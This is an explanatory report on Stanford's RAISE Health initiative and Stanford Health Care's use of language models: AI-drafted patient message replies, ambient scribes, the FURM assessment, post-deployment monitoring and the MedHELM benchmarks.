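# Stanford RAISE Health and the use of large language models in patient care

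## What RAISE Health is and what its leaders said in 2023

RAISE Health (Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health) is a joint initiative of Stanford Medicine and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a university-wide research institute. Stanford announced it on 14 June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It aims to guide the responsible use of AI in biomedical research, education and patient care. RAISE Health convenes and advises people, while Stanford Health Care, the adult hospital and clinic system, runs the hospital's software. Stanford Health Care began trying language models on its patients' messages that same year.

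RAISE Health appears to have no single policy on language models. Readers have to piece together its 2023 position from a launch announcement, a letter by the dean of the medical school and short statements by six professors. The hospital's executives were publishing their own views at the same time, and these only partly overlap with RAISE Health's.

A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Shah, Entwistle and Pfeffer (2023) give a simple example in *Creation and Adoption of Large Language Models in Medicine*. A model trained only on the questions "where are we going" and "where are we at" learns that "going" follows "where are we" with a probability of one half. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, learned such probabilities from roughly 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People then tuned it by writing sample answers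 to requests and ranking the model's own answers.

Language models hallucinate because predicting the next word favors likely sentences, whether or not they are true. A hallucination is a statement by a model that nothing in its source material supports. In a hospital, that material is often the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's notes, test results, orders and history. If a summary mentions an allergy found nowhere in the record, it contains a hallucination. Shah and his co-authors instead define hallucination as output that is factually wrong but statistically plausible. A lucky guess that the record does not support is therefore a hallucination under the first definition but not the second.

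### The launch and its aims

Stanford HAI (2023) gave the initiative three tasks: set up a "go-to platform" for responsible AI in health, define a framework of ethical standards and safeguards, and regularly bring together experts and decision makers. The platform was to host standards, tools, models, data and best practices from Stanford and elsewhere. The announcement covers AI in general and does not mention LLMs by name.

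The meetings are the easiest of these promises to confirm. Nearly 4,000 people attended the first symposium on 14 May 2024, according to Stanford University's *Inaugural RAISE Health symposium tackles AI's role in medicine* (2024). The latest took place on 2 June 2026, according to Stanford University's *RAISE Health Symposium* listing. The ethical framework is harder to confirm, since RAISE Health still listed "defining" such a framework among its areas of focus on its website in March 2026.

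To show why the work was urgent, Stanford HAI cited a survey in which most Americans said they would be uncomfortable with their provider using AI in their care. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reports the finding. In December 2022, Pew asked 11,004 adults about a provider who *relied* on AI for tasks like diagnosing disease and recommending treatment (Advisory Board, 2023). Only 38% expected this to improve health outcomes. The announcement stretched the finding somewhat, because a patient who objects to AI making a diagnosis may not mind AI that types up the visit.

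Such a patient would probably still want to know about it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 adults, in which 81% said a provider should tell them if AI is making a diagnosis and 72% said the same of AI that takes notes during an appointment. In the same survey, 63% wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care. Only 16% believed a provider had ever used it in their care, while 46% were not sure. Pew asked different questions in the two surveys, so they cannot show whether discomfort has changed since the launch.

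### Who leads it, and who runs the hospital

RAISE Health's first leaders were Lloyd Minor, dean of the School of Medicine and the university's vice president for medical affairs, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who was then co-director of HAI. By the end of 2023, Stanford was calling them executive co-sponsors and had named professors Russ Altman, Sanmi Koyejo, Curtis Langlotz and Sylvia Plevritis as co-leaders.

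Minor's role has not changed, but it is less clear who now represents HAI. In June 2025, Armitage called the computer scientist James Landay "RAISE co-lead" in *Stanford Health AI week convenes experts in AI, biomedicine, education, pediatrics* (2025), yet in March 2026 RAISE Health's site still listed Li as executive sponsor and co-director of HAI. In May 2026, the university merged HAI with its data science initiative and kept the HAI name. According to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026), Landay continues as the institute's director, while Li remains founding director, co-chairs the advisory council and advises Stanford's president on AI. Landay is probably Minor's working partner now, with Li a sponsor at least in name.

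Stanford Medicine includes the School of Medicine, Stanford Health Care and a children's health system. HAI is not part of it. Minor told the podcast host Kawasaki that he oversees strategy for the whole medical enterprise, while David Entwistle is chief executive of Stanford Health Care and Paul King of the children's system. Minor therefore connects RAISE Health to the hospital, but this does not put either one in charge of the other.

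Stanford Medicine's strategy chief, Priya Singh, discussed RAISE Health and the FURM assessment separately in a 2025 interview with Dorman and Larsen of the advisory firm Brunswick. She described the FURM assessment, a review of whether an AI tool is fair, useful and reliable, as Stanford Medicine's way of vetting AI for its own system. She described RAISE Health as an effort toward standards that many organisations could share. A tool or paper from the hospital does not represent RAISE Health's position unless the people who produced it say so.

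### The six leaders' hopes and worries

In its November 2023 issue, Stanford's medical magazine asked all six leaders what made them optimistic about AI and what deserved more attention. Their answers appear in Stanford Medicine's *Cautiously optimistic*. The issue date comes from Spector (2023), *AI explodes*.

Minor worried that errors in health care and biomedical research "can have life-altering consequences". Minor thought the field was still in a "wow" phase and would soon need consistent policies for developing AI, using it and evaluating it over the long term. These policies, in Minor's view, should also help to close long-standing health inequalities. In *Defining AI's place in health and medicine*, a letter in the same issue, Minor wrote that academic medical centres, including Stanford's, had begun to study how LLMs such as ChatGPT could improve care and reduce clinicians' workload.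 Minor also warned that AI had already fallen short in biomedical research, typically because of "biased or otherwise faulty data".

Li talked mostly about funding and independence. Private investment in AI far exceeded public investment, which Li called unhealthy for the country and the field. Li also wanted trusted bodies to assess the technology, in a role like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US. None of the other five leaders explicitly asked for an outside evaluator.

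Altman, who works on drug discovery, hoped LLMs might explain a diagnosis, prognosis and treatment to patients in clear English. He thought the concerns about privacy, fairness and justice were reasonable, and wanted models that need less power and data so that large technology companies would not dominate the field.

Langlotz, a radiologist, shared the hope about explanations: patients can now open their own records, and a model could rewrite them in a language and at a reading level that suits each patient. Langlotz also warned that any bias in the data passes into the system trained on it, and that even a sound system may achieve nothing because there is "no guarantee that clinicians will have the bandwidth" to act on its output. This is in tension with Minor's hope of a lighter workload, since a draft or an alert saves time only if reading and checking it takes less time than the work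 it replaces. In 2023, none of the six offered a measurement of that.

Koyejo, a computer scientist, cared most about testing to find out "what works and what breaks". Koyejo's group had built a framework for evaluating the trustworthiness of models like ChatGPT and argued that some claims of surprising new abilities in LLMs did not hold up under scrutiny. Koyejo also wanted to involve people affected by a system in its design and to keep "humans in the pipeline", to help avoid repeating past biases.

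Many hospitals rely on a version of that last idea, the "human in the loop", a person who checks a model's output before anyone acts on it. At RAISE Health's June 2026 symposium, Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, questioned this safeguard, arguing that people are very bad at staying vigilant over a tool that is usually right. After 25 correct answers in a row, he said, hardly anyone looks hard at the next one. He called the resulting comfort "false reassurance", according to Stanford University's *9 big ideas from Stanford Health AI week* (2026).

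Plevritis, who studies cancer, was the most excited about the science. Generative AI can capture structure in DNA, proteins, images and health record entries as well as in sentences, and Plevritis's field was already using AI to predict a patient's next clinical event. However, most academic institutions lack the computing power and data needed for this work.

### The hospital leaders' argument in JAMA

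Three executives of Stanford Health Care had already made a longer and more pointed case in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, in August 2023. Nigam Shah is the hospital's chief data scientist, Entwistle its chief executive and Michael Pfeffer its chief information officer. None of them was among RAISE Health's six leaders, and they don't mention the initiative in their article.

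Shah and colleagues thought that doctors should be asking how medicine's needs ought to shape LLMs, instead of how LLMs would reshape medicine. In their view, the profession had made the same mistake before, when it left the design of most health information technology to others, and technology companies were again "deciding what is right for medicine".

Part of their remedy was to change how models were trained. General-purpose models had not been trained on medical records or tuned for particular medical tasks. The three wanted health systems to write shared collections of sample requests with correct answers, such as a request to summarise a patient's past specialist visits, and to train shared open-source models on their own data. They thought smaller models might do the job cheaply. Their example was Alpaca, a Stanford model that cost $600 to make and matched the performance of an OpenAI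 model with 25 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Shah and colleagues used the analogy of a driving licence to discuss how to prove that an LLM is fit for medical use. A would-be driver takes a written exam and a road test, while the car goes through safety tests at the factory. They argued that declaring an LLM fit to give medical advice because it had passed the US medical licensing exam was close to giving the car the written exam. In their view, an acceptable claim would specify the task and the workflow in which clinicians used the model, and report whether an outcome chosen in advance improved or worsened. They also criticized existing evaluations for not measuring the benefit of a clinician and a model working together, which is how hospitals would use these systems.

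The hospital's executives and RAISE Health's leaders agreed on the need for evaluation but differed over who should do it. Li looked to publicly trusted bodies and Minor to policy, whereas Shah and colleagues wanted the medical profession to do it through tests in real deployments. Stanford Health Care's later tools should also be judged by Shah and colleagues' standard, since its own chief executive signed it.

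### Who warned about hallucination

Stanford researchers had encountered the problem before RAISE Health existed. On 31 March 2023, a group that included Shah published early results in Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a set of 64 questions that had come up during care at Stanford, and twelve clinicians compared the answers with those of an expert consultation service. The clinicians judged 91% of GPT-3.5's answers and 93% of GPT-4's to be safe, and marked the rest as potentially harmful, mainly because of hallucinated citations.

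A safe answer was not necessarily correct. GPT-4's answers agreed with the known answer 41% of the time and GPT-3.5's 21%, and for more than a quarter of the answers the clinicians could not tell whether they agreed. The wording of the replies also varied widely when the researchers repeated a question on other days. In one pair of GPT-4 replies, the first described no significant difference between ibuprofen and acetaminophen in their effect on blood sugar, and the second described a possible small effect from each. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but people at Stanford knew of these results eleven weeks before the launch.

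The word "hallucination" does not appear in RAISE Health's founding statements (the launch announcement, Minor's letter and all six contributions to the magazine), and none of them describes a model inventing facts. Minor's remark about life-altering errors covered health care and research in general. Koyejo's call to test what breaks would cover hallucination but did not name it. In August 2023 Minor did at least concede that generative models needed to improve when he predicted that they would become "more and more accurate", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI in medicine is both 'overhyped' and 'underhyped,' says Stanford's dean*. Speakers at later symposia may well have been blunter, but in 2023 the explicit warning came from Stanford's clinicians and researchers.

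Shah gave the warning about inaccuracy most often. The JAMA article lists hallucination among the problems that evaluation should help solve. In an interview about the article for Stanford Medicine's blog, Shah said that health care has to learn to spot such inaccuracies and preempt them, because "you can't afford factual errors". In Stanford Medicine's *Medicine's AI boom*, Shah predicted that generative AI would not play a prominent part in medicine any time soon because of doubts about its accuracy and trustworthiness. The same article describes a pilot already under way at Stanford, led by the gastroenterologist Patricia Garcia, in which a tool based on ChatGPT drafted replies to patients' requests for medical advice.

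## The first tools in the clinic: drafted messages and ambient scribes

In July 2023, a month after RAISE Health launched, Patricia Garcia's pilot brought a language model into the daily work of some Stanford Health Care clinics. The model drafted replies to the messages patients send through the online portal. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* that these messages increased by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and became a leading cause of burnout among clinicians.

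### From a patient's message to a draft reply

When a message arrived, Stanford passed it to Epic, the company that makes the hospital's EHR software. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, sorted the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which combined the message with the last clinic note and a few facts from the record, such as the patient's age and allergies. GPT-4 then wrote a reply. The clinician saw the draft in the EHR and could start from it or from a blank page. Nothing went to the patient until the clinician sent it. The system skipped messages in languages other than English, messages with attachments and messages sent by someone else on the patient's behalf.

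Over five weeks, 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists, had access to the drafts. They sent 12,844 replies, and a draft was available for 75% of them. On average, a clinician started from the draft in 20% of the replies that had one. Pharmacists in primary care did so 44% of the time, compared with 15% for doctors and advanced practitioners in the same clinics. These figures count clicks on a "start with draft" button, so they do not show how much of the model's text reached the patient.

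The drafts saved no time. Clinicians took about 12 seconds longer per reply than in an earlier five-week period, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet among the 73 who answered surveys before and after the pilot, average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and average work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale of 0 to 4. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long.

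That is plausible, but the average clinician used fewer than nine drafts in five weeks, which seems too few to account for such a large drop. Survey respondents may have used more. Garcia and colleagues also concede that the tool's novelty and clinicians' awareness of being studied may have biased the results in the tool's favor.

Clinicians commented most often on the drafts' tone, with 14 negative remarks and 10 positive ones. One thought patients could tell the drafts were automated, because they looked like the replies "we get on airline websites". Accuracy received five negative comments and four positive ones. Garcia and colleagues saw no adverse safety signals, but they did not measure clinical errors in the drafts, so how often GPT-4 hallucinated is unknown.

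Pfeffer, one of the three hospital executives who wrote the 2023 JAMA article, was also a co-author of this study. The pilot met part of that article's standard because it specified a task and a workflow and measured clinicians working with the model. However, it measured outcomes only for clinicians and did not ask patients whether the replies were better.

Stanford announced the results on the day of publication, 20 March 2024. In *AI assists clinicians in responding to patient messages at Stanford Medicine*, Armitage (2024) writes that Stanford Medicine had been bringing various AI tools into health care, while ensuring safety and privacy, "with guidance from the RAISE Health initiative". This remark is about Stanford's AI tools in general, and Armitage does not describe the guidance or say that RAISE Health chose, tested or approved the message drafts. According to the announcement, Garcia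 and Stephen Ma led the research with support from the Department of Medicine and Stanford's technology team.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. Many felt less burdened, but the measured time savings were inconsistent. Much of this evidence concerns GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so clinicians might now find more of the drafts worth using.

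### How an ambient scribe works and where errors enter

An ambient AI scribe drafts the note that a clinician has to put in the record after each visit. Stanford chose DAX Copilot, made by Nuance, a Microsoft company. The clinician tells everyone in the room about the recording, then starts it in a phone app. The software transcribes the conversation, and a language model separates the medical content from the small talk and writes a draft in four parts: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The draft appears in the record within minutes, and the clinician corrects and approves it.

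Errors can enter at each of these steps. In March and April 2024, Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 of Stanford's first users for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*. (The lead author is Shreya Shah, not the Nigam Shah of the JAMA article.) Some problems started with speech recognition. Doctors described misheard words and homonyms, and one did not use the scribe when working with an interpreter.

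The drafts also left things out. The software works only from audio of the visit, so a rash the doctor sees or a lump the doctor feels will be missing from the note unless the doctor mentions it aloud. One doctor found it awkward to narrate an examination this way. Another said the drafts missed subtleties that depend on how a person says something.

The language model can also add things nobody said. One doctor recorded a one-line introduction before entering the room so the software would get the pronouns right, presumably because it would otherwise guess. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, an October 2026 review, lists hallucinated and omitted content among the reasons to keep checking the quality of AI-written notes.

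The last safeguard is the clinician's review, which a busy clinician may rush. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) argues that clinicians can fail to read polished, grammatical text critically, and calls the effort of supervising it "verification burden". None of the 21 studies it reviewed had measured that effort with a validated instrument. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because a misheard word often looks odd on the page, but a doctor has to remember a symptom to notice that it is missing.

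In the interviews, 28 of 33 comments by Stanford's doctors about the scribe's accuracy were negative, as were 15 of 18 about the length of its notes. These figures count comments and don't measure how often the scribe made errors. All 16 comments about mental effort were positive. One doctor said, "I don't know if it saved time, but it saved anxiety." Heavy users were more likely to volunteer for an interview, so the sample may make the scribe look better than it was.

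### Stanford's pilot and the decision to expand

Forty-eight Stanford physicians tried DAX Copilot between November 2023 and January 2024, and 38 of them completed surveys before and after. Shah, Devon-Sand and colleagues (2024) report in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes* that task load fell by 24.42 points and burnout by 1.94.

The abstract gives these changes without the range of either scale, so they are hard to interpret. Many of the same researchers measured task load from 0 to 100 in the message pilot, and if they used that scale again, a fall of 24 points is very large. The burnout scale was probably not the 0-to-4 exhaustion scale from the pilot, because clinicians there started at 1.95, and a fall of 1.94 would have left them with almost no exhaustion.

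A before-and-after survey can show that respondents felt better at the end than at the start, but not why. Workloads may have changed over the same months, or the physicians may have enjoyed trying something new. Stanford also gave them training, weekly support sessions and personal help on request, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Physicians give AI scribes a thumbs-up* (2025), and this attention may have helped by itself. Ten of the 48 did not complete both surveys, and disappointed users may be overrepresented among them. Researchers could have surveyed a control group without the scribe over the same months and subtracted its change from that of the scribe's users.

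The hospital's computer logs provide a check on the surveys, though they also lack a control group. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed the logs for 45 physicians in a companion paper, also called *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes*. The physicians used the scribe in 55% of visits, and the median time per note fell by 0.57 minutes, or about 34 seconds. Daily time on documentation fell by about 7 minutes and total time in the EHR by about 20. The total fell by almost three times as much as documentation, which is odd because a scribe only writes notes. Changes in medians need not add up, but something else may well have changed during the pilot.

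Stanford expanded before these papers came out. On 11 March 2024, Armitage (2024) announced in *Ambient artificial intelligence technology to assist Stanford Medicine clinicians with taking notes* that clinicians across Stanford Health Care would soon have the app. HIT Consultant's *Stanford Deploys Nuance AI-Powered Clinical Documentation* (2024) quotes Pfeffer as looking forward to introducing it "across all of our facilities and clinics". The pilot had ended less than three months earlier, and its survey results first appeared in a journal in December, nearly nine months after the announcement.

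The hospital did have a preliminary survey to inform its decision. About 96% of the physicians found the scribe easy to use, 78% said it sped up their note-taking and two-thirds said it saved time. Stanford Health Care's page for patients, *What Is DAX Copilot?*, gives the same figures. An early decision is easier to defend when a doctor has to approve the tool's drafts. Still, for most of 2024 outsiders could judge the scribe only by physicians' opinions of it.

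### The randomized trial at UCLA

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) later tested the same product in a two-month trial that began in November 2024. They randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, to a competing scribe called Nabla, or to their usual way of working. They published the trial in NEJM AI in November 2025 as *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*.

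Nabla reduced the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX Copilot, the product Stanford had chosen, reduced it by 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so the trial found no clear effect on time. The UCLA physicians used DAX in only a third of their visits, far less than Stanford's pilot group, which would dilute any saving. But low use cannot be the whole explanation, because the Nabla group used its scribe even less and still saved time.

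The results on well-being were more favourable to DAX. Compared with the control group, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a 0-to-4 scale with DAX and by 0.23 with Nabla, though the Nabla result was not quite statistically significant. Task load, measured from 0 to 400, fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, or about 10 and 8 points on a 100-point scale. If Stanford's pilot used a 100-point scale, its estimate for DAX was more than twice as large as the controlled trial's. Heavier use at Stanford could explain part of the gap. The UCLA researchers treated burnout and task load as secondary outcomes and called for larger trials to confirm the results.

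Physicians in both scribe groups said they "occasionally" came across clinically significant inaccuracies, with average scores of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on five-point questions. The researchers recorded one mild adverse event. Like the comments at Stanford, these scores reflect only the errors that physicians noticed.

In a second randomized trial, 66 practitioners in two states got access to a scribe at different times over 24 weeks. Consultant360 reports that the scribe reduced work exhaustion, while professional fulfilment rose too little to be statistically significant.

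### Results from 2026

Stanford's most detailed evidence on whether scribes save time comes from its emergency department. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,344 visits with and without DAX Copilot over 13 months. After adjustment for patient age, case urgency, department area and each physician's habits, documentation during the shift took 72.6 seconds (28%) less per visit with the scribe. Physicians spent about 9 seconds more on notes after their shifts.

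Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that the scribe would save 24 minutes in an eight-hour shift if a physician used it for all 20 patients. Physicians used it in only 18.2% of visits, a saving of between four and five minutes per shift. They chose when to use it and tended to do so with younger and less urgent patients. The researchers ran several checks for bias from this selection and found little sign of it, but could not rule it out. They also did not assess the quality of the notes, so it is unclear whether the drafts were shorter because they were more concise or because they left things out.

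Studies elsewhere have found similar savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a multisite study in which clinicians with scribes spent no less time on records outside working hours than those without. Only 32% of users used the scribe in at least half of their visits. The average saving was 13.4 minutes of EHR time for every eight hours of scheduled patients, according to the October 2026 review.

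Doctors tend to believe they save more time than this. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes according to the logs, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most participants reported saving hours each week outside clinic. Participants' burnout symptoms did not change significantly. The gap between logged and reported savings is a reason to be wary of the reports from Stanford's pilot, where two-thirds of physicians said the scribe saved time.

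For burnout, Gong and colleagues pooled three studies of ambient scribes and found that work exhaustion fell by an average of 0.35 points. They rated the certainty of the evidence on burnout as low because it came from a few small groups of volunteers who had adopted the tools early. They calculated that the true effect in a new setting could range from a fall of about one point to a rise of a third of a point.

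Patients at Stanford mostly accept the scribe. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,202 English-speaking adults after visits where a clinician had used one. About 70% found it helpful and 74% wanted their clinician to use it again, while 19% did not. Sixty percent of the respondents were 70 or older, and the response rate is unknown. The survey did not cover privacy, trust or accuracy. Stanford's clinicians must tell patients before recording, which most Americans in Pew's 2026 survey said they wanted.

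### Should doctors in training use scribes?

In March 2024, Stanford planned to give the scribe to resident physicians and medical students as well as experienced clinicians, Armitage reported. Whether residents should have it was still disputed on 1 June 2026, when two Stanford physicians, Tracy Rydel and Leonardo Aliaga, debated the question at a symposium on AI in medical education. That symposium, held during Stanford Health AI Week, was separate from the RAISE Health symposium the next day.

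Supporters argued that scribes would let residents spend less time on paperwork and engage better with their patients. Opponents replied that writing a note is itself practice in clinical reasoning, because the writer has to decide which findings matter and what they mean together. Trainees who leave this work to software may never learn the skill, a risk that speakers at the symposium called "never-skilling", while experienced doctors may lose a skill they already have. In a live poll of the audience, support for scribes in residency fell from 69% to 54%, according to Stanford University. The audience had just heard a debate, so the poll is better evidence of how persuasive the arguments were than of what happens to trainees' skills.

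*Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* (2026), which describes a pilot in a residency programme, offers a compromise. Its seven recommendations include requiring trainees to master note-writing before they use a scribe and to edit every draft. The first directly addresses never-skilling. The second depends on the sustained vigilance that Wachter doubted people could manage, and trainees have less experience than senior doctors to help them spot errors in a fluent draft.

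## How Stanford tests AI tools before and after adoption

Stanford's pilots of AI message drafts and scribes each tested one product, using surveys and time logs chosen for that pilot. A hospital that expects to adopt many AI tools needs a routine for testing them. At the first RAISE Health symposium, in May 2024, speakers discussed what such testing should cover and how to pay for it.

Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, said four questions drive the adoption of any digital health tool: whether it works, whether it works in the institution considering it, who will pay for it, and who is legally responsible. A developer can gather evidence that a tool works in general, but whether it works in a particular hospital depends on that hospital's patients, staff and software. According to Stanford University, other speakers wanted developers to disclose where their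 training data came from, what they originally built the tool to do, and whether it would keep learning from future patients.

Nigam Shah said that doing the science properly for one model takes about ten years. Shah estimated that if 123 residency and fellowship programmes each tested and deployed one model that rigorously at every site, it would cost $138 billion, or about $1.1 billion per model. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $200,000 to fit one model into a hospital's workflow. At that price, $1.1 billion would pay for roughly 5,600 installations, which is close to the number of hospitals in the United States, so Shah may have had the whole country in mind.

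"We can't afford it," Shah told the audience. Shah proposed making rigorous testing cheap enough to repeat, rather than testing less. Shah thought this would take partnerships, because the people who know how to test rigorously and those who know how to work at scale are in different organisations. Shah and others had already proposed a nationwide network of laboratories to share the work.

### The FURM assessment

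Stanford Health Care has its own procedure for taking an AI tool from proposal through testing and approval to monitoring, called the Responsible AI Lifecycle (RAIL), which dates from 2023. The hospital's FURM assessment overlaps with much of it. Callahan and colleagues mention RAISE Health's plan for an ethical framework as background, but credit the assessment to the hospital's data science team.

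An assessment begins when a clinician, researcher or vendor proposes a use for AI. The team maps who will see the model's output and what they will do in response, then runs a simulation to estimate the benefit. The simulation accounts for limits on staff time, because a model that flags 100 patients a day is of little use to a nurse who can call 20. Financial analysts project costs and revenue over several years.

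For the ethics review, the team interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives. The questions cover seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm and patient autonomy. Interviewers ask, for instance, who is responsible for the model's performance, whether staff can switch it off, and what patients should know about it. Leaders of the hospital and the medical school read the resulting report at a monthly meeting and recommend whether to proceed.

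If they do, the team works out how to run the model on the hospital's systems, tests it on past patient data and finds someone to take responsibility for the budget. It then plans a "silent" deployment, in which the model runs on current patients but nobody sees its output. If the results match expectations, a "loud" deployment follows, in which staff act on the output and the team measures what changes, sometimes using randomization.

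By March 2024 the team had completed the first stage for six proposals, and two had moved towards implementation.

| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Projected to pay for itself | Moved to implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | about 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | about 5,800 | Yes | No |
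| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | about 2,700 | No | No |
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | about 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | No | No |
| Screening for a type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | No | No |

No proposal that needed outside money advanced, although Callahan and colleagues say that a tool does not have to pay for itself. The heart attack tool would have reached too few patients to justify its cost, and the cancer tool required full-time nurses. The documentation tool went ahead even though ethics reviewers warned that it could increase billing and so raise patients' out-of-pocket costs. It seems that more of these decisions were made for financial reasons than for ethical ones, though six cases is a small sample.

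### A worked case: screening for arterial disease

Peripheral arterial disease narrows the arteries that supply the limbs, usually the legs. Doctors often find it late, when a patient may already need an amputation. The proposed model estimated a patient's chance of developing the disease within a year. It would screen people aged 50 or over who had a Stanford primary care doctor, no cancer and no earlier diagnosis of the disease. If that chance exceeded a set threshold, an alert would prompt the doctor to confirm the diagnosis with a test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm.

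The team simulated three types of model at different staffing levels. A deep learning model did best at every level, but beyond a certain point adding nurses did not help, because the specialists had no room for more patients. Having nurses run the process helped when doctors were tired of alerts, even if there were few nurses. Testing only the model's accuracy would not have shown any of this.

The financial projection was favourable, with much of the revenue coming from cardiovascular surgery on newly diagnosed patients. A significant part of the margin would come from testing people the model had wrongly flagged. The hospital also decides how readily the model flags patients, so it has an uncomfortable financial incentive to flag more of them.

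One stated aim was to miss fewer cases among patients who are neither white nor male, but based on the data, most of the people screened would probably be white. The reviewers did not know whether there would be enough other patients to detect a benefit or a harm. They also expected people to use the risk score for unplanned purposes once it was in the record. They still recommended planning how to deploy and evaluate the tool. The published report omits most of the figures as confidential, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning it presents.

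This was a conventional risk model, and language models fit the process less well. For the GPT-4 message drafts, the data science team did only the ethics review because it considered the usefulness and financial estimates unnecessary. The pilot then found that the drafts saved no time, which is the kind of result a usefulness estimate is meant to predict. Still, the hospital probably learned more from five weeks of real use, with clinicians checking every draft, than it would have from a simulation.

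*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* makes a different criticism, that the FURM assessment leads to a well-informed decision but includes no standard performance test that a model must pass. Callahan and colleagues do have the team choose measures for each tool, such as how many cases it misses. This suits a hospital that reviews both sepsis alerts and billing software, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the hospital held two tools to the same standard.

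### Monitoring after adoption

A tool that passes every test can still get worse later. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a model for diagnosing COVID-19 whose accuracy varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital that checked it only in its best weeks would have overestimated its accuracy.

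Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, set out the framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. It has three parts:

- **System integrity** is whether the software runs without errors and survives changes to the systems around it. An update to the EHR could, for example, stop test results from reaching a tool that otherwise works.
- **Performance** is whether the output remains accurate as medical practice, and therefore the data, changes.
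- **Impact** is whether clinicians and patients still benefit. A scribe could run perfectly and write accurate notes without making anyone's day easier.

For each tool, a monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, and who must act if the numbers change and how. Assigning that response matters most, because monitoring can't protect anyone unless someone is responsible for switching the tool off. The framework covers generative AI as well as older prediction models, and the hospital has published monitoring results for ChatEHR, its language model assistant.

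### MedHELM and the move away from exam questions

Hospitals also need to know which language model to try, and most published tests were of little help. In a 2025 JAMA review, Suhana Bedi and colleagues examined 519 studies that evaluated language models in health care. Stanford HAI noted that only 5% of the studies used real patient data.

Koyejo gave the same figure at the 2025 RAISE Health symposium, adding that 95% of evaluations looked at accuracy while only 16% assessed bias or fairness. Koyejo called for more representative data and for ways to detect bias as a model runs. In Armitage's account, the 5% applies to studies of health care AI in general, a broader subject than the review's.

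Bedi then helped lead a Stanford project to build better tests, described in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Koyejo, Pfeffer and Nigam Shah were among the co-authors. The team started with a list of tasks from the JAMA review and reorganised it with a clinician's help. They then asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to check the list and suggest missing tasks. The final version has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories, grouped into five categories: clinical decision support, note writing, patient communication, research assistance and administration.

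The researchers then assembled 37 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, with at least one for each subcategory. They took 19 from earlier work, adapted five from existing data and created 13, nearly all from health records. They keep 14 of the 37 private, partly so that developers cannot train a model on the answers. Other groups can submit a model, and Stanford will run it on the private data and publish the scores.

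Thirteen of the benchmarks call for free text, such as a clinic note, rather than a fixed answer. For these, three language models act as a jury and rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the same answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians.

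Bedi and colleagues take this as support for the jury, and it suggests that replacing one clinician with the jury would lose little. But 0.43 is a low threshold, and an automatic measure of how closely an answer resembles a reference text reached 0.44, almost as high as the jury. The 56 answers also came from only two of the 13 benchmarks.

The tests covered nine models, all now old. They scored highest on patient communication (0.76 to 0.89 out of 1) and note writing (0.74 to 0.85). Scores were lower for research assistance and decision support, and lowest for administration (0.53 to 0.63). No model scored above 0.35 on calculating medical values from a patient's notes, writing database queries or assigning billing codes.

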